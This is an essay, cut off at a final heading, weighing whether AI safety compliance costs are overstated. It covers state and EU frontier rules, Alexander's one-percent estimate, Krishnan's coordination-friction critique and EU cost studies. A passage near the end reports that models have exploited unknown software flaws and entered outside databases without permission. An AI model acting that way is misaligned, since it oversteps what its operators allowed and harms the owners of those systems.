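# Are the compliance costs of AI safety regulation overstated?

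## What AI safety rules require and what counts as a cost

AI safety rules are laws that require companies to assess, limit and disclose the dangers of the artificial intelligence they build or use. A compliance cost is anything a company spends or gives up to meet such a rule that it would not have spent or given up otherwise. Opponents expect these costs to be high. Supporters answer that compliance will cost the largest developers about one percent of what they spend on a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and that industries have exaggerated such costs before. The two sides often have different laws in mind and count different things as costs, so their claims are hard to compare.

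Frontier rules apply to the few companies that train the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models. Broader rules apply to firms of any size that build or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or lending. A cost estimate for one kind of rule is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the other.

### Duties on frontier developers

California was the first American state to act, with SB 53. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

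Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and it may not punish safety staff who report dangers.

Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do if it could, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect the model from theft. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of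 the models.

Under SB 53, a developer designs its own safety framework, and the law penalises it for breaking that framework. The developer does not have to wait for a permit, run a prescribed test or reach a set level of safety. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is carrying out the law, describes this as trusting companies to design their risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. A developer therefore sets part of its own compliance cost, since an ambitious framework costs more to follow than a thin one.

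New York's RAISE Act was originally harsher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law is close to California's SB 53, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains some additions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large developers must register with a new state office and pay a share of its running costs. The office may add reporting requirements later, so nobody can yet calculate the law's full cost.

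Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), which finds the three state laws otherwise very similar. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

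The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the broad kind that underlies chatbots, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The provider must then also test the model against deliberate attack, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at that threshold costs tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies exceed it. The European threshold has no revenue test, so a young company with a large model and few sales can face the full European duties while avoiding most of California's.

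### Duties on AI in use

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply according to how a system is used, regardless of computing power or revenue. The uses listed in Annex III include recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing, education, policing and migration. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among the duties. Providers must also document the system, have its conformity with the rules assessed and monitor it after sale.

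These duties were due to start in August 2026. Days before, the EU postponed them through a simplifying law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113* of the AI Act, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. Systems already on the market by those dates stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus also extended lighter paperwork and lower fines, previously limited to small firms, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports.

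| Law | Who must comply | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in New York |
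| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Firms that provide or use AI for listed purposes | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 inside regulated products | As for general-purpose models |

The EU ceilings come from Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024. The Act sets a higher ceiling, €35 million or 7% of turnover, for practices it bans, such as social scoring. In all three states, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

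### What official estimates count

Economists define the cost of a rule as the value of whatever people give up because of it, and money spent on compliance is only the most visible part. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), a study of American environmental and workplace safety rules, lists categories of cost and notes which ones government agencies usually include in their forecasts. Federal agencies had to prepare a forecast for any rule likely to cost more than $100 million a year. The last column of the table below applies the main categories to AI.

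| Cost | Do official estimates count it? | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and operation | Yes | Computing for safety tests, staff, audit fees |
| Government monitoring and enforcement | Rarely | The offices that receive incident reports |
| Legal and transaction costs | Sometimes | Checking one release against several laws |
| Waiting time | Sometimes | A release that waits for an assessment |
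| Shifted management attention, disrupted production | No | Senior researchers drawn into compliance work |
| Discouraged investment, retarded innovation | No | Products abandoned, firms that never start |
| Innovation that the rule stimulates (a saving) | No | Cheaper methods of testing |
| Closures and job losses | Sometimes | Start-ups that leave the market |

Direct costs are those that would appear in a compliance budget: staff, testing, equipment, audits and lawyers. Indirect costs are everything else, such as delays and firms that are never founded. Harrington and colleagues instead count management attention and disrupted production as direct costs, but they agree that official estimates leave both out.

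Agencies omit these losses mostly for practical reasons. They lack credible data, and many of the losses can be estimated only for regulation as a whole, since no one can say which of forty rules discouraged a given investment. The omitted sums could be large. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole American economy in which the long-run cost of regulation exceeds direct compliance spending by 30 to 50 percent. They also cite studies of how much a firm's total costs rise for each dollar it reports spending on pollution control. One study of the steel industry found increases of up to $12, while another, covering 11 industries, found 80 cents, which would mean that each dollar spent saved 20 cents elsewhere in the factory. These results are too far apart to justify assuming that a rule's hidden costs are either large or zero.

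Agencies rarely count the government's own administrative expenses. In New York and Illinois, however, large developers pay those expenses through fees, so any estimate of what these states' AI safety laws cost firms should include them.

### Baseline

A cost estimate compares the world with the rule to a baseline, the world without it. Before the rule takes effect, the analyst has to predict both. Afterwards, the analyst can observe the world with the rule but still has to guess the baseline. Harrington and colleagues call constructing baselines one of the most difficult and contentious parts of the work.

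For frontier rules, the baseline, meaning what developers would spend without the law, matters a great deal, because the California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on its framework, tests and reports, and would have spent $8 million without any law. The compliance cost is $2 million, but someone who adds up everything the company spends on activities the law mentions will report $10 million, five times as much.

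If the company began its voluntary programme partly to head off legislation, some of the $8 million is a cost of regulation too. The law also prevents the company from cutting the programme in a lean year or a tight race with a competitor, as it might otherwise have done. Both points push the true cost above $2 million, by an amount that can't be calculated from the company's accounts.

Estimates that add up the full cost of each state's law also count the same documents twice, because the laws overlap. A developer that complies with California's SB 53 has already done most of the work for New York's RAISE Act, which adds faster reporting, registration and a fee. Illinois's law mainly adds an audit.

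### Unit cost and total cost

Even with a settled baseline, "the cost" may mean the cost per firm, the cost per unit of harm prevented or the total for everyone the rule covers. Harrington and colleagues use an invented example to show how these can differ. A regulator expects a rule to cover 100 plants, each cutting its emissions from 100 units a day to 25 at a cost of $200,000. The total cost is $20 million for a reduction of 7,500 units a day, or about $2,667 per unit.

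Now suppose there turn out to be 200 plants, each was emitting only 50 units before the rule, and compliance costs $100,000 per plant. The total is still $20 million, as the regulator predicted. The cost per plant is half the forecast, so the regulator overestimated it. But the rule removes only 5,000 units, at $4,000 each, so the regulator underestimated the cost per unit removed.

For frontier rules, the number of firms is easier to forecast than the cost per firm because few companies train models of that size, so errors in the total will usually come from the cost per firm. For high-risk systems, the number of firms affected is also uncertain. A regulator could estimate the cost per system correctly and still get the total badly wrong by misjudging how many firms use AI to screen job applicants. Nobody can yet calculate the cost per unit of harm prevented for frontier rules, because catastrophic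 risk can't be measured in a unit like tons of pollution.

### Three meanings of "overstated"

People who call compliance costs overstated may mean that industry's estimates are too high. Firms know their own operations better than regulators do, but they have a motive to exaggerate when they want to stop a rule. They can also overestimate in good faith because they have not yet looked for the savings they will find once they have to comply. A company that expects a rule to hurt its rivals more may instead have a motive to understate the cost, and this could be true of a large AI developer that calls a rule affordable.

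A separate claim is that the government overestimates costs. This has different consequences, because a regulator that does so will tend to choose weaker rules. Harrington and colleagues point out that the two claims are easily confused. In the debate over American limits on sulphur dioxide, early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, while permits to emit a ton sold for about $150 in the late 1990s. Some commentators cited the gap as proof that the government overestimates costs, although the $1,500 estimate came from industry.

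Either claim can be tested by comparing a predicted cost with a measured one, provided that both include the same items, which they often don't. For California's low-emission vehicle standard, two estimates made after the fact differed widely, mainly because they treated indirect costs differently.

The remaining claim is that the true cost is small compared with the benefit, whatever anyone predicted. Testing this requires an estimate of the benefit, which a comparison of cost forecasts with actual costs can't provide. Suppose a frontier AI law costs the companies it covers a total of $20 million a year. If the catastrophe it guards against would cause $1 billion in damage, the law pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of that event by 2 percentage points. If the damage would be $100 billion, 0.02 percentage points is enough. Halving the cost estimate halves the required risk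 reduction, while raising the damage estimate from $1 billion to $100 billion cuts it by a factor of 100.

The figure of one percent of a training run compares the cost with the developer's budget, so it helps show whether the company can afford the rule. By itself it supports none of the three claims, and it doesn't show whether the rule is worth having, since a company can easily afford a rule that achieves nothing.

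## What frontier safety rules cost the largest developers

The one percent figure comes from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in December 2025. He roughly estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal to assess whether safety laws would make the United States lose its lead over China in AI.

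### How Alexander reached one percent

Alexander began with testing, which means checking whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help someone build a biological weapon. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran such tests on publicly available models. He guessed that METR spent $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he rounded the total up to $25 million for a developer doing the same work itself.

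Alexander then guessed that OpenAI would spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6. The testing budget is 0.1% of the lower figure and 0.03% of the higher one, and he used 0.1%. He asked people who work at AI labs whether this seemed right, and they said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, 1% of training costs.

Alexander also roughly estimated the cost of rules that might come next. He had heard that campaigners would ask for third-party audits and for location verification, which confirms where an AI chip physically is. He did not know the details and allowed "maybe another 1%", bringing his total to 2%. If American developers have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and compliance makes each training run 2% more expensive, the Americans can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best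 instead of 10 times.

None of these inputs is a measurement. Alexander does not report how many lab employees he asked or where they worked. The employees had heard the 0.1% figure before they gave their own, which may have pulled their answer down. Lab employees who talk to a blogger sympathetic to safety rules may also be more relaxed about those rules than their colleagues.

### What a training run costs

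Alexander's figure for GPT-6 looks far too high for a single run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the world's largest AI developers, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the company's stock market filing that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was nearly $10 billion, according to *The finances of AI*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic therefore spent less on all its computing in nine months, including computing for customers, than Alexander's lower guess for one model.

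Estimates for individual training runs are much smaller. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The most expensive run in Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data up to July 2026, in *The price of the frontier*, cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

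Alexander may have meant the cost of the hardware. Epoch puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so his range would pay for between two-thirds of one such centre and two of them. The estimates for individual runs include the cost of the chips only for the time a model uses them. That is the better basis here, because a developer will also use the same data centre for later models and for customers.

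The table compares two sums with several measures of what developers spend. The first is Alexander's $25 million for testing, and the second is $250 million, which is ten times that figure to allow for friction. Each sum's share of spending varies by a factor of hundreds depending on the measure used.

| Compared with | Amount | $25 million is | $250 million is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's higher guess for GPT-6 | $75 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% |
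| Alexander's lower guess for GPT-6 | $25 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026, doubled to give a year | $11.9 billion | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| OpenAI's projected R&D computing in 2025 | $9 billion | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| One run costing $1 billion | $1 billion | 2.5% | 25% |
| OpenAI's final runs for released models in 2024 | $500 million | 5% | 50% |
| One run costing $100 million | $100 million | 25% | 250% |

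The OpenAI projection for 2025 comes from Epoch AI. The two rows for a full year of research are the fairest comparison for an annual testing budget, because a developer tests several models a year and pays for the tests out of its whole research budget. The direct cost is 0.2% to 0.3% of that budget, two or three times Alexander's figure but still small.

The friction estimate is harder to defend. If the lab employees meant that friction adds 1% to the cost of any run, it comes to $10 million on a $1 billion run, which is less than the testing budget it is supposed to include. If they meant ten times the testing budget, it would be a quarter of that run's cost. Alexander's account fits either reading, so his 1% holds only for a developer spending around $25 billion. Any estimate for a smaller developer depends on which reading the employees intended.

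Alexander's conclusion about China depends much less on the denominator. If compliance added 5% to the cost of training, a tenfold lead would shrink to 9.5, and at 10% it would shrink to 9.1. He compares this with projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggles chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington permits the sale of advanced chips. An error of several percentage points in the estimate of compliance costs is small compared with these differences.

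### What testing and safety work cost

Alexander's estimate of the direct cost is also uncertain, but errors in it matter less. If METR and Apollo each spent twice what he guessed, that cost would rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of his lower figure for GPT-6.

A larger problem is that outside evaluators now do more than test public models, and the additional work takes up developers' staff time, which evaluators' budgets don't include. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report on the danger from models that automate AI research. It recommended that the company improve its internal surveys of how employees use its models, with a bigger sample and more detailed answer options.

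Figures for safety work as a whole are scarce. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Anthropic has reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Computing power is also an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports.

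Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that would be about $360 million, or some $700 million a year. This estimate is rough, since one week may not be typical and the $5.93 billion may cover more than the company counts as research. Alexander's $25 million is still small next to what this one developer already spends on safety. But hardly any of the $700 million is a compliance cost, because no American law requires a developer to do safety research.

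### Coordination friction

Rohit Krishnan accepted most of Alexander's essay but rejected the method behind the 1%. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argues that the calculation works only if a company can keep its compliance work separate from everything else it does, and that no company can. New obligations bring in people whose agreement others need, which slows the whole organisation. Krishnan calls this coordination friction. It matters most if AI systems begin to improve their successors, since a small loss of speed would then compound.

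Krishnan gives the example of Facebook, whose legal department, by Krishnan's count, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the workforce, but Krishnan thinks the department puts a far greater strain on the business than 2.5%. Krishnan concedes that Facebook must think the slowdown worthwhile, since it keeps the department. Krishnan also expects compliance work to deter the young researchers the labs most want to hire, and expects rules to accumulate, as they did in American finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

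Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that his estimate already included coordination friction. He had put the strictly monetary cost at 0.1% to 0.2%, then multiplied it by ten to allow for complexity, personnel and delay, so he argued that raising it again would count the friction twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while Krishnan saw it as a structural limit on speed that need not grow in proportion to spending. Krishnan was still willing to accept 1–2% as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost.

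Alexander is right about the double counting, but his only evidence that ten was the right multiplier is the opinion of the people he asked. Krishnan has no measurement either. The Facebook case rests on an impression of how much lawyers slow a company down, and Krishnan told a reader that the figure of 2,000 was pieced together from older numbers and included people who were not attorneys. A legal department also handles contracts, privacy, employment and lawsuits, so its effect on the business is weak evidence of the effect of a single law.

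Alexander equates a tenfold lead in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each equal multiplication of computing power adds the same amount of time to a lead, the 2% loss he allows for is equivalent to a delay of three to six days. A rule that held up each new generation of models for two weeks while the rest of the company waited would exceed that allowance.

Whether a safety rule slows a developer down depends on where the work falls in the schedule. Tests that run alongside other work take staff time and chips, but a test that everyone must wait for delays the whole company. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not make developers wait for official approval. They delay a release only if its report is late or the developer's own framework calls for a pause. Krishnan's limit on velocity would therefore have to come from slower decisions inside the company, which may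 be real but is a weaker mechanism than a compulsory wait. The objection is much stronger against rules that require approval before release.

Krishnan's list of troublesome laws also includes Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination by AI systems in use. Alexander had not counted that law among the safety rules whose costs he was estimating, though he thought it could do serious harm by scaring small businesses and nonprofits away from AI.

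### Estimates for the RAISE Act

One of the few attempts to estimate the working hours needed to comply with a frontier AI law came from a critic of New York's RAISE Act. City Journal's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) is an op-ed that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, also published. It discussed the June 2025 version of the bill, which covered models costing $100 million or more to train. That version required regular third-party audits and five years of record-keeping, and set fines of 5% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones.

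The op-ed reports how long several leading language models, asked to read the bill, estimated a frontier developer would need to comply with it. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The op-ed treats this spread as a sign of how unpredictable the bill's costs are, and warns that policymakers tend to play such costs down. In an earlier comparison covering three other AI bills, language models' estimates of initial costs were often close to the official ones, but their estimates of later costs were higher.

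The critic's estimate is a guess produced by language models, and a wide spread between such guesses may be due more to the models than to the bill. Even taken at face value, the estimate is low. At $500 an hour, its upper figure for the first year comes to $1.4 million, which is 1.4% of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill would have covered and 0.14% of a $1 billion run. That is far below Alexander's $25 million, probably because the language models' estimate mostly covers paperwork while Alexander's includes the tests.

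The gap between this estimate and Krishnan's picture of compliance is even wider. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If compliance took the same share of its workforce as the legal department does at Facebook, it would occupy about 130 people. By the language models' estimate, it would occupy one or two.

The op-ed's author also complained of duplication, asking why a developer must show that releasing a model is reasonable if an independent audit already certifies that the model complies with the developer's safety protocols. New York later dropped the audit requirement, so the estimate applies to a version of the bill that never took effect.

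The AI Alliance, which represents open-source AI developers, objected more broadly, telling New York's lawmakers that the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not control and so drive talent and investment elsewhere. The law might have led a company to hire elsewhere, but moving would not have done much to avoid the law, which applies to models made available in New York wherever the developer has its offices.

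Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote that the RAISE Act would "not require many changes" from the current practice of the vast majority of AI companies. By August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), argued in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that this disproved the claim that the largest developers could not follow such rules. Their argument shows that compliance is possible but not that it is cheap, since a company may sign a costly code to keep selling in a large market.

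### Audits and heavier rules

Alexander expected third-party audits to come next, and Illinois passed a law requiring them seven months later. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. The first audits are due in 2028, so there is no measured price yet. Alexander's allowance of 1% would be $250 million on his lower figure for GPT-6, ten times what he allowed for all of a developer's testing. On a $1 billion run it would be $10 million, less than he thought Apollo alone spends in a year.

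Three features of the Illinois law will probably raise the price. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors have little experience applying such standards to frontier models. The requirement that auditors be independent shrinks an already small pool of qualified firms. The developer must also find staff to answer the auditor's questions every year.

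The rest of the law should cost less than its length suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a regulatory model that the three states now share. Illinois adds duties on internal whistleblower reporting and bars its cities and counties from regulating AI, which spares developers a layer of local rules. Levi and colleagues describe the same statute as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Both descriptions are accurate, since developers need lawyers to confirm where even nearly identical laws differ.

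None of the three state laws requires location verification for chips, the other item in Alexander's second 1%. Some current proposals go well beyond anything he priced. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that each lab devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the effect on a lab that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Any increase for safety research has to come from capability research or customer service. In Gan's main scenario, the regulator may reduce the services customers receive by up to 11.5% over an 18-month period of rapid progress, or about two months' worth.

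Gan also cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's published safety share was 6% of computing power. Raising it to a third would have shifted about $1.6 billion of computing in the first half of 2026, or $3.2 billion over a year, more than a hundred times Alexander's testing budget. A developer would get safety research for that money, so it would not be a pure loss. But the one percent estimate covers only rules about testing, disclosure and audits, so it is not evidence that a spending quota would be cheap.

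### What developers already did voluntarily

Alexander attributes all of the estimated $25 million to the law, but the largest developers were testing their models for dangerous capabilities before any state required it. If a developer already ran four-fifths of the tests, the law would add $5 million to its costs.

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said the law formalises practices that responsible labs already follow voluntarily. The company had had a published policy on extreme risks since 2023 and had released detailed reports on the capabilities and safety tests of its new models. Much of the framework it wrote for SB 53 grew out of that work. The law did create some extra drafting, because Anthropic kept the older policy as a separate voluntary document, but the company intends the new framework to serve other regulators as well.

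A company in that position also has a motive to call the law easy to follow, since its competitors may have to change more to comply. Anthropic says it supports the law partly because no lab can quietly drop the practices once they are compulsory.

One anonymous reader of Krishnan's essay, who claimed many friends among researchers at the labs, made a similar point with less at stake. The reader wrote that leading labs already did almost everything on Alexander's list, with one possible exception. The reader also disputed Krishnan's worry about recruitment, saying that current compliance work on frontier models is mostly designing and running tests, which resembles applied research and which researchers are generally happy to do. Both this account and the claim that compliance repels talent are hearsay.

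The cost of compliance depends on what a developer was already doing. A company that had published nothing before 2026 had to write its framework from scratch, set up incident reporting and perhaps hire its first evaluators. The law costs such a company much more than it costs Anthropic, so an industry average would be misleading. The extra cost is largely intended, because the law brings the least careful developer up to the standard of the others.

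The baseline for measuring compliance costs also changes as developers adopt safety practices voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic announced plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. On thezvi's reading of its stock market filing, the company will do this alone if necessary, though it wants the rest of the industry to join before it slows development. If the evaluators are in place by 2028, much of the work for an Illinois audit will already be part of Anthropic's normal operations, and the measured cost of SB 315 to the company will be lower than it would have been in 2026.

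Some voluntary safety measures cost more than anything the state laws require. Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). No state law required the delay, so its cost is not a compliance cost.

### SB 53's first year

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Since then, no developer appears to have published what it spent on complying. No American frontier law therefore has a measured cost yet, and both Alexander's 1% and his critics' estimates remain predictions.

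The companies' general accounts cannot fill the gap. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year, which means it rises by 2% roughly every five days. A compliance cost of 1%, 2% or even 5% would not be visible against such growth. The growth does show that the law has not stopped the company from expanding, but it does not show that compliance is cheap.

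The cost may also change as California settles how to apply the law. Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the state still has to decide, among other things, which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. Requiring more detailed frameworks would raise the cost for every large developer. Singer and colleagues also expect serious incidents to become more frequent. Models have already exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission, and each incident that meets the law's definition requires an investigation and a report to the state.

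SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, but not what that costs them. Anthropic's figures on computing power are the nearest substitute, and the company has suggested that other labs regularly publish comparable ones. Even if every lab did, the figures would show only how much each one devotes to safety, and readers would still have to guess how much it would devote without the rules.

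## What broader AI rules cost the firms they cover

Rules for AI in use reach thousands of firms, so forecasters usually estimate the compliance cost for one firm or AI system and multiply it by the number of firms or systems covered. To estimate the cost for one, they list the tasks a rule creates, guess how many hours each takes, multiply the hours by a wage and add anything the firm has to buy.

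### How the 17 percent figure came about

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act. They estimated the cost of five requirements from an earlier policy paper, because there was no legal text yet. They took the hours from standard tables the German government uses to forecast the burden of paperwork, and used a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. The table shows their result for one AI system, with the hours rounded.

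| Requirement | Hours of work | Hired staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 79 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The largest item is a fifth of an employee's working year, at €12,800. Renda and colleagues assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, the middle of a range of prices they found on commercial websites. Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives 17%.

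Industry experts said that €32 an hour was too low a wage for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the compliance cost would be about €53,000, or 31% of the €170,000 development cost. But a firm that pays such wages would also spend more on development, so the share would rise by less.

The 17% applies to a firm that does none of the required work already. Most firms that sell AI check its accuracy and keep some records, so Renda and colleagues also estimated how much of the work firms would do without the law. They assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, would already be doing half of it and that other sectors would gradually catch up. This cut the expected cost for 2025 by 36%, to €18,629 per system, or 11% of development cost. These assumptions may be wrong, since nobody had surveyed what firms actually did.

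They then estimated the number of systems by dividing the forecast size of the European AI market by €170,000, and assumed that 10% of those would be high-risk. On that basis, the five requirements would cost the EU between €347 million and €726 million in 2025. Certification by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000 per system and raise the higher total to about €1.5 billion. The estimates leave out external legal advice and the cost of waiting for certification.

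### How €726 million became €10.9 billion

Three months later the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), which put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. The five-year figure can be reproduced from the Commission's study, whose upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion if every AI system in Europe is high-risk and no firm already follows any of the required practices.

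In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Moritz Laurer and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the think tank that led the original study, objected to both assumptions. They also disputed the Center's claim that sectors worth about 35% of the economy were high-risk, because the draft law covered only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not a school's other software.

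According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, replied that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems will be high-risk. He was right that the 10% was a guess, and the Commission itself expected 5% to 15%. But a higher fraction wouldn't justify his total. If 35% of AI spending were high-risk, the study's upper estimate for 2025 would be €4.0 billion before allowing for existing practice and €2.5 billion after.

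### Where €400,000 comes from

The other well-known figure, which is unrelated to the €170,000 system, is the cost of building a quality management system. This is the documented set of procedures a company uses to control how it develops and checks its products. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one.

Renda and colleagues used estimates by Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, for a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Setting up the quality system would cost €80,100 to €160,100, and having an outside body audit it would cost €32,550 to €65,100. An information security system and its audit would add €62,550. Documentation and review for the product itself would cost €13,000 to €37,500, and staff training and general paperwork would cost €4,800. Running costs would be €71,400 a year, mostly one person's salary. The total for the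 first year would be €264,400 to €401,450. Six of the 11 experts who answered a survey at the study's workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic.

The €400,000 figure is the top of a range for the first-year cost to a firm with 100 employees and no quality system, not the cost of each AI system. A second product would add only the cost of its own documentation and review, and the firm's second year would cost €71,400. For a firm of 50 people, Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000.

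A company that already has a quality system would pay €189,150 to €246,200 in the first year. That looks too high because it includes €62,400 for an employee to maintain the system, a salary that Renda and colleagues say such a company would already be paying. Without it, the range is €126,750 to €183,800.

Laurer and colleagues' argument about the €400,000 is weaker than their argument about the 17%. They suggested that the Center had made up the figure by adding two of theirs together, but the original study adds the same two and prints the total. The real dispute was about the baseline. In the article that quotes Mueller, Commission staff said that the official impact assessment left out quality systems because most companies making AI already had them, and that including them would be "misleading". This is plausible for a manufacturer of medical devices, but less so for a young software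 company that sells a tool for screening job applicants.

### How the conditions disappeared

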